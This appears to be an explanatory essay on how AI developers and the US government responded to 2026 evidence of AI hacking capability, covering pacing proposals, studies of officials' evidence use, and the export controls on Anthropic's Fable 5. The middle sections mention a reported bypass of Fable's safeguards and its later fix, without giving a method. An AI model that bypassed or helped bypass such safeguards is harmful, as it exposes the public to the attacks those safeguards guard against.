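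OpenAI also paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and put a longer hold on its largest planned run, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). New monitoring took up roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. OpenAI gave up time and computing power, but it attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face breach, the early results on Astra and rapid internal progress, not to a specific rule. After such a public failure, caution also protected its reputation, so we can't tell from this episode whether the evidence or that incentive mattered more. OpenAI plans to revise the framework, and it would be a bad sign if the new version made the Critical level harder to reach or weakened the safeguards required there.

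The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report and added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said that the team still existed and that the leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks. A few weeks earlier, Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the previous safety chief's role. The EU's code of practice recommends against combining responsibilities in this way.

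OpenAI announced its concern about Astra about a week after the reported closure, so the reorganisation didn't stop it from reaching an unwelcome conclusion. But the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold will find it harder to insist on a delay if their manager is also responsible for finishing the research.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since argued that companies shouldn't be left to make these decisions alone. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said transparency laws were no longer enough. According to a BestHub summary, Amodei's reasons included the many serious software flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic had previously concentrated on transparency laws, so the change looks like a response to evidence.

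*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law covering risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and controls on the overall pace of development. One proposal is to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

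A law of this kind would address several of the failures described above. Evaluators inside the company would see results that it might prefer not to publish, and the company couldn't rewrite the law when it was about to apply. A waiting period for every company would also answer Anthropic's argument that a company pausing alone achieves little. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with such evaluators, and in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* it promises them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

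David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry shaping regulation to serve itself, according to Axios' December article *AI leaders beg*. Audits and resident evaluators cost a rich company proportionally less than a small one, and Anthropic would have less to change than a competitor that has never let evaluators in. AP (2026) also reported that Amodei is asking for a slower pace while Anthropic speeds up.

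The charge fits the waiting period less well. A waiting period would fall hardest on whichever company has the strongest model and give its competitors time to catch up, and Anthropic had just told investors that it expected AI to double its own rate of progress. Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Whether the law favoured large companies would depend on details such as which developers it covered and who chose and paid the evaluators. Whether Amodei and Anthropic have commercial motives or good intentions doesn't settle whether a waiting period is a good idea.

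## Judging whether a government responded soundly

If Congress rejects a law like the one Amodei proposes, its members may still have believed the evidence about AI risk. Officials may lack the staff, money or votes to act on a danger they believe in, or may act on one they doubt in order to please voters. Two studies of local government show that officials' decisions can differ greatly from their beliefs, even on cheap and uncontroversial policies.

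### What Brazilian mayors did with research

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, 764 officials, nearly half of them mayors, guessed how much an early childhood programme would improve children's cognitive skills in their own town. They then said how many of their 100 tickets in a prize draw they would give up to see the result of a real study. They clearly wanted the information, offering 45 tickets on average, worth roughly $36. But they offered only 9% more for studies with over 1,400 participants than for studies with about 130.

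After seeing a result, officials moved about a third of the way towards it on average, though 28% didn't move at all. They gave larger studies more weight, but not enough. One American study was 38 times as large as another, so by the researchers' rough calculation, officials should have given it about 38 times as much weight relative to their prior beliefs. They gave it only about five times as much. Elected leaders therefore seem to neglect variance much as Vivalt and Coville's participants did.

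Hjort and colleagues found no sign overall that people updated more on good news than on bad. However, the larger studies happened to find smaller effects, so bad news tended to come from better evidence, which could have hidden a bias towards good news. Among studies of similar size, good news raised the updating weight by 0.10 to 0.12, but these estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero or from the 0.17 that Vivalt and Coville found.

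The other experiment measured whether evidence changed what governments did. At a national conference, the researchers invited a random half of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session about trials showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. One to two years later, 32% of the uninvited mayors' municipalities were sending reminders. Attending the session made a mayor's municipality about 10 percentage points more likely to send them, with a 95% interval from about zero to 21 points. Because most of the invited mayors did not attend, inviting 100 mayors led to only about four more municipalities sending reminders.

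The session may have worked by reminding mayors that such letters exist rather than by convincing them with numbers. The letters also cost little and have few opponents. Mayors would probably have adopted an expensive or divisive policy less often, even if they believed equally strong evidence for it.

### Why US cities ignored their own results

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, studied 30 US cities that had tested small changes to letters and e-mails, such as simpler wording on a notice about an unpaid fine. The cities ran 73 trials between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that helps governments run experiments. The cities had helped design the changes and settled any legal or political objections before starting, but they kept the tested change in only 27% of cases.

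| Trials in which | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| The change appeared to do harm | 25% |
| The change appeared to help, but chance could explain it | 25% |
| The change helped, and chance was an unlikely explanation | 30% |
| The city's contact person had since left | 19% |
| The contact person still worked there | 33% |
| The city created a new letter or e-mail for the trial | 12% (6 of 52) |
| The city modified a letter or e-mail it already sent | 67% (14 of 21) |

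Changes with larger effects were adopted somewhat more often, but that difference could be due to chance. Forgetfulness doesn't explain which changes were adopted either, because staff who mentioned remembering a result recalled it correctly in 14 of 15 cases. Adoption depended mainly on existing routines. A city that already sent a letter had someone whose job was to send it and only had to change the wording, while a city that had created a letter for the trial usually went back to sending nothing.

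The cities didn't choose at random which trials would use an existing letter, so they may have cared more about the subjects of those trials. But the gap was just as large between trials in the same city. It also appeared for e-mails, so postage costs don't explain it. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would help them adopt successful changes, they ranked priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

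This suggests that governments will act fastest on AI through powers and routines they already have. It also means that inaction on a new kind of danger is weak evidence that officials disbelieved the warning.

### The American response to Mythos

The second Trump administration began with a low opinion of AI safety work. On his first day in office in January 2025, Trump rescinded an order by President Biden that asked developers to run safety evaluations, as Axios recounts. Weeks later, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and argued that countries would win the future by building AI. Neither man gave a probability for any particular danger, so nobody can calculate exactly how much the evidence of 2026 should have changed their views. Readers can still compare the evidence at each step with what officials said and did.

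| Date in 2026 | Evidence available | Weight it deserved | Belief officials expressed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview; AISI's tests | High on finding software flaws, low on attacking well-defended systems | AI-assisted hacking could threaten the financial system | Urgent meeting with bank leaders |
| 21 May | No new test results reported | None | Reviewing models could cost the US its lead over China | Trump calls off the signing of an order |
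| 2 June | As in April, plus a rival model of similar ability | High on finding flaws | AI creates new national security concerns | Trump signs a voluntary order |
| 12 June | Amazon's report of a bypass, with a government review | Probably low, but the review is unpublished | Two new models are a national security threat | Export controls |
| 30 June | A fix for the bypass; tests by CAISI | High for this bypass, low for others | Fable 5 is now in line with US interests | Controls lifted |

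According to CSIS, Anthropic claimed in April that Mythos Preview could exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had reason to advertise this ability, but AISI independently tested the model and confirmed that it was unusually good at hacking. An official who had thought such models were years away should have revised their views on AI hacking a great deal, and their views on other AI dangers much less.

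By early May, the White House's cyber office was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* cites one source who said the plan was older than Mythos. The Week's *AI* quotes the journalist Tina Nguyen, who gave two further reasons for the administration's change of direction: other countries were writing their own AI rules, and Sacks had lost his post as the president's chief AI adviser in March. Mythos was probably the main reason, given how quickly the emergency meetings followed its announcement, but some of the change might have happened without it.

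### The order Trump postponed, then signed

The order planned for 21 May required little of AI companies. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft that mostly directed agencies to protect their own networks. Companies could choose to give the government early access to their models for up to 90 days, and the draft explicitly ruled out using this process to create a licensing scheme.

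The White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that parts of the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks had spoken to Trump since the previous evening. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reports that, according to some of its sources, the signing was postponed because several chief executives couldn't attend. Their absence may have contributed, but it doesn't explain why Trump said he disliked the text or why the version he later signed was weaker.

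No new test results had appeared, so Trump can't have changed his mind about how dangerous the models were. He may have changed it about the harm the order would do. A company that waited 90 days would fall behind one that didn't, and an analyst cited by Frazier and Rozenshtein pointed out that developers had recently released six models within three months, perhaps more than the government could review. These arguments are reasonable, but people with a stake in the outcome made them by telephone at the last minute, and one official said Sacks had called "unbeknownst to anybody". Officials who favoured the order therefore had little chance to reply.

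The industry wasn't united against the order. OpenAI reportedly supported it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026). More than 60 of Trump's political allies had urged him that week to adopt stricter rules that made testing mandatory.

Trump's 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), cut the early-access period to 30 days but kept most of the rest. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening federal networks and directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and the government could find and fix software flaws together. These measures fit the April evidence well, because if AI can find flaws faster, fixing them becomes more urgent, whatever one thinks of regulating AI companies.

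The order also gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to decide which models the voluntary reviews would cover and how they would work. When the next alarm came ten days later, the government had no agreed procedure for handling it. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without a procedure the White House would improvise under pressure, which they called "a recipe for overreach".

### The June directive

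On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners and made Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, generally available. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on 11 June during a call with the White House about something else. Officials encouraged Jassy to tell Treasury Secretary Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos.

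The next day, the government told Anthropic to take both models down within 90 minutes. Anthropic didn't comply, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

Amazon's report was credible because the company had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and so had little reason to exaggerate. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. Their calls would make the warning much stronger if they had found problems themselves, but not if they were repeating Amazon's report.

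Even a credible report of a narrow bypass should change beliefs only slightly, because many experts think every current model has narrow bypasses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official saw a 10% chance that Fable's safeguards were weak enough to allow serious attacks. If testers would find a narrow bypass within days in 95% of models with weak safeguards and 80% of models with strong ones, finding one should raise that estimate only to about 12%. A bypass that unlocked a wide range of hacking skills would be far stronger evidence. If testers would find one within days in 40% of models with weak safeguards and 2% of models with strong ones, finding one should raise the estimate from 10% to 69%.

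A 12% chance that a model is dangerous could still justify withdrawing it. If leaving a dangerous model online were 20 times as harmful as withdrawing a safe one, withdrawal would make sense above about 5%. But then the earlier estimate of 10% was also too high, and the official should have objected before the release. By Anthropic's account, the government knew about the release in advance and didn't object. A small update can explain that reversal only if officials were already close to objecting.

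The legal basis for the directive was also new. Commerce had long treated remote use of software as outside its export rules, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for a licence requirement covering every foreign person worldwide on these grounds. An export control was also an odd match for the stated danger, since an American criminal could use a bypass as easily as a foreign one. Officials may have mainly feared foreign access, or they may have chosen an export control because Commerce could send a letter within hours, while the new review process didn't exist yet. The second explanation is plausible because officials in the US city study also mostly acted where they had an existing channel.

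### What each side says happened

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor, previously known software flaws. The company had seen no bypass that worked across a broad range of hacking tasks, and it had spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US government and AISI before release. It later reported that eight other models, some much weaker than Fable, could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. Anthropic has a clear interest in playing the problem down, but anyone with the report could check the claim about the other models by running the same test on them.

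According to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Sacks said that Amodei had denied the bypass was a serious risk and refused to fix it. A source close to Anthropic disputes that the company refused. Digital Today reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed Amazon's findings and that the administration judged the evidence sufficient. Administration officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order of 2 June, but the order called only for voluntary cooperation, through a process that agencies hadn't yet designed.

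Many security executives sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. She had seen more of the evidence than most commentators, though it was Anthropic that had shared the report. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes how nearly 80 executives and experts, led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, asked the government to lift the controls. They argued that the models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that withdrawing them hurt the people who defend networks. People who use these tools for work have an interest in keeping them, but they are also well placed to judge what the tools can do.

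### Why the government reversed course

The government began relaxing the controls on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to over 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the rest four days later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter blocked the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. This is good evidence about that bypass, but it provides almost no evidence about the others that testers will find.

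Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The finding about the old safeguards matters more, because it suggests that Fable wasn't especially dangerous on 12 June. Officials had told CAISI that month to stop publishing its assessments, so the public has only Anthropic's summary.

If officials learned from these tests that they had overestimated the danger, lifting the controls was a sound update. But Anthropic also made concessions, promising the government earlier access to important new models, computing power for its research and faster warnings about bypasses. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason to settle. The public record doesn't show whether the tests or the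 concessions mattered more.

### Which explanations fit

The explanation that officials learned soundly from a surprising capability best fits April and early May. Officials who had dismissed safety testing began to consider it soon after strong evidence appeared, and the network defences in the June order addressed the danger the evidence revealed. But this explanation can't account for 21 May, when policy moved the other way without new evidence about the models.

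Lobbying is the most likely explanation for the postponement, since the timing of the calls, Trump's remarks and the shorter access period all point to it. It is still unknown whether the callers gave Trump a good argument or only reminded him who would be displeased. Lobbying explains the June directive less well, because the directive hurt a leading US company and alarmed others. A competitor may have wanted that result, but nobody has identified all the companies that called.

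Amazon's report probably triggered a decision that officials were already close to making, so overreaction to that one report doesn't fully explain the directive, even if the response was excessive. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with alleged links to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic says the company cut off that access when asked. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable's release.

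Factional or personal conflict is the hardest explanation to assess. In March, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. After the directive, one official complained about Anthropic, saying "they screwed us". Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Distrust can be a legitimate reason to discount a company's assurances, especially if the company has already given access to an organisation that officials consider unsafe. Distrust becomes a bias when officials also use it to judge things they could check directly, such as whether other models can do what Fable did.

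Comparing how the government treated different companies would help separate bias from caution. Jassy told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every leading company's models were a concern, yet the directive covered only Anthropic's. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. That would be a fair reason for the difference, but the security executives disputed the claim. Mayer Brown notes that on 26 June another developer limited its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. This suggests that officials were worried about more than just Anthropic, although they sent Anthropic an order and the other developer only a request.

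The remaining questions depend on records that don't appear to be public.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Amazon's report and the NSA's review | Whether the bypass unlocked abilities that other models lacked |
| CAISI's tests of the old safeguards | Whether Fable was unusually dangerous on 12 June |
| Notes of the calls on 12 June | Whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem |
| Any drafts of the controls from before 9 June | Whether officials had decided before Amazon's report |
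| Notes of the calls on 20 and 21 May | Whether Trump heard new arguments about cost |

The first row matters most. If the NSA found that the bypass gave access to hacking skills unique to Fable, the directive was a defensible response to strong evidence. If it found only what Anthropic describes, officials gave the report far too much weight or acted for other reasons. A customer's lawsuit against the directive might have made some of these records public, but the case may end now that the government has withdrawn the controls.

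### A checklist for any government's response

1. What did officials say they believed before the evidence arrived? Look for dated statements about the specific danger, not general attitudes to regulation.
2. What evidence did they have on the day they acted? Leave out anything that became known later.
3. How much more likely was that evidence if the danger was real than if it wasn't? Count several reports from one source as one.
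4. What else changed at the same time? If policy moved and the evidence didn't, look for new arguments about cost, new advisers or pressure from interested parties.
5. Does the action address the stated danger? If it doesn't, officials may have had another motive, or no better tool.
6. Would the same evidence about a different company have led to the same action?
7. If officials did nothing, did anyone have the authority, staff and routine to act?
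8. If they reversed the decision, had they learned something about the danger, or received something in return?
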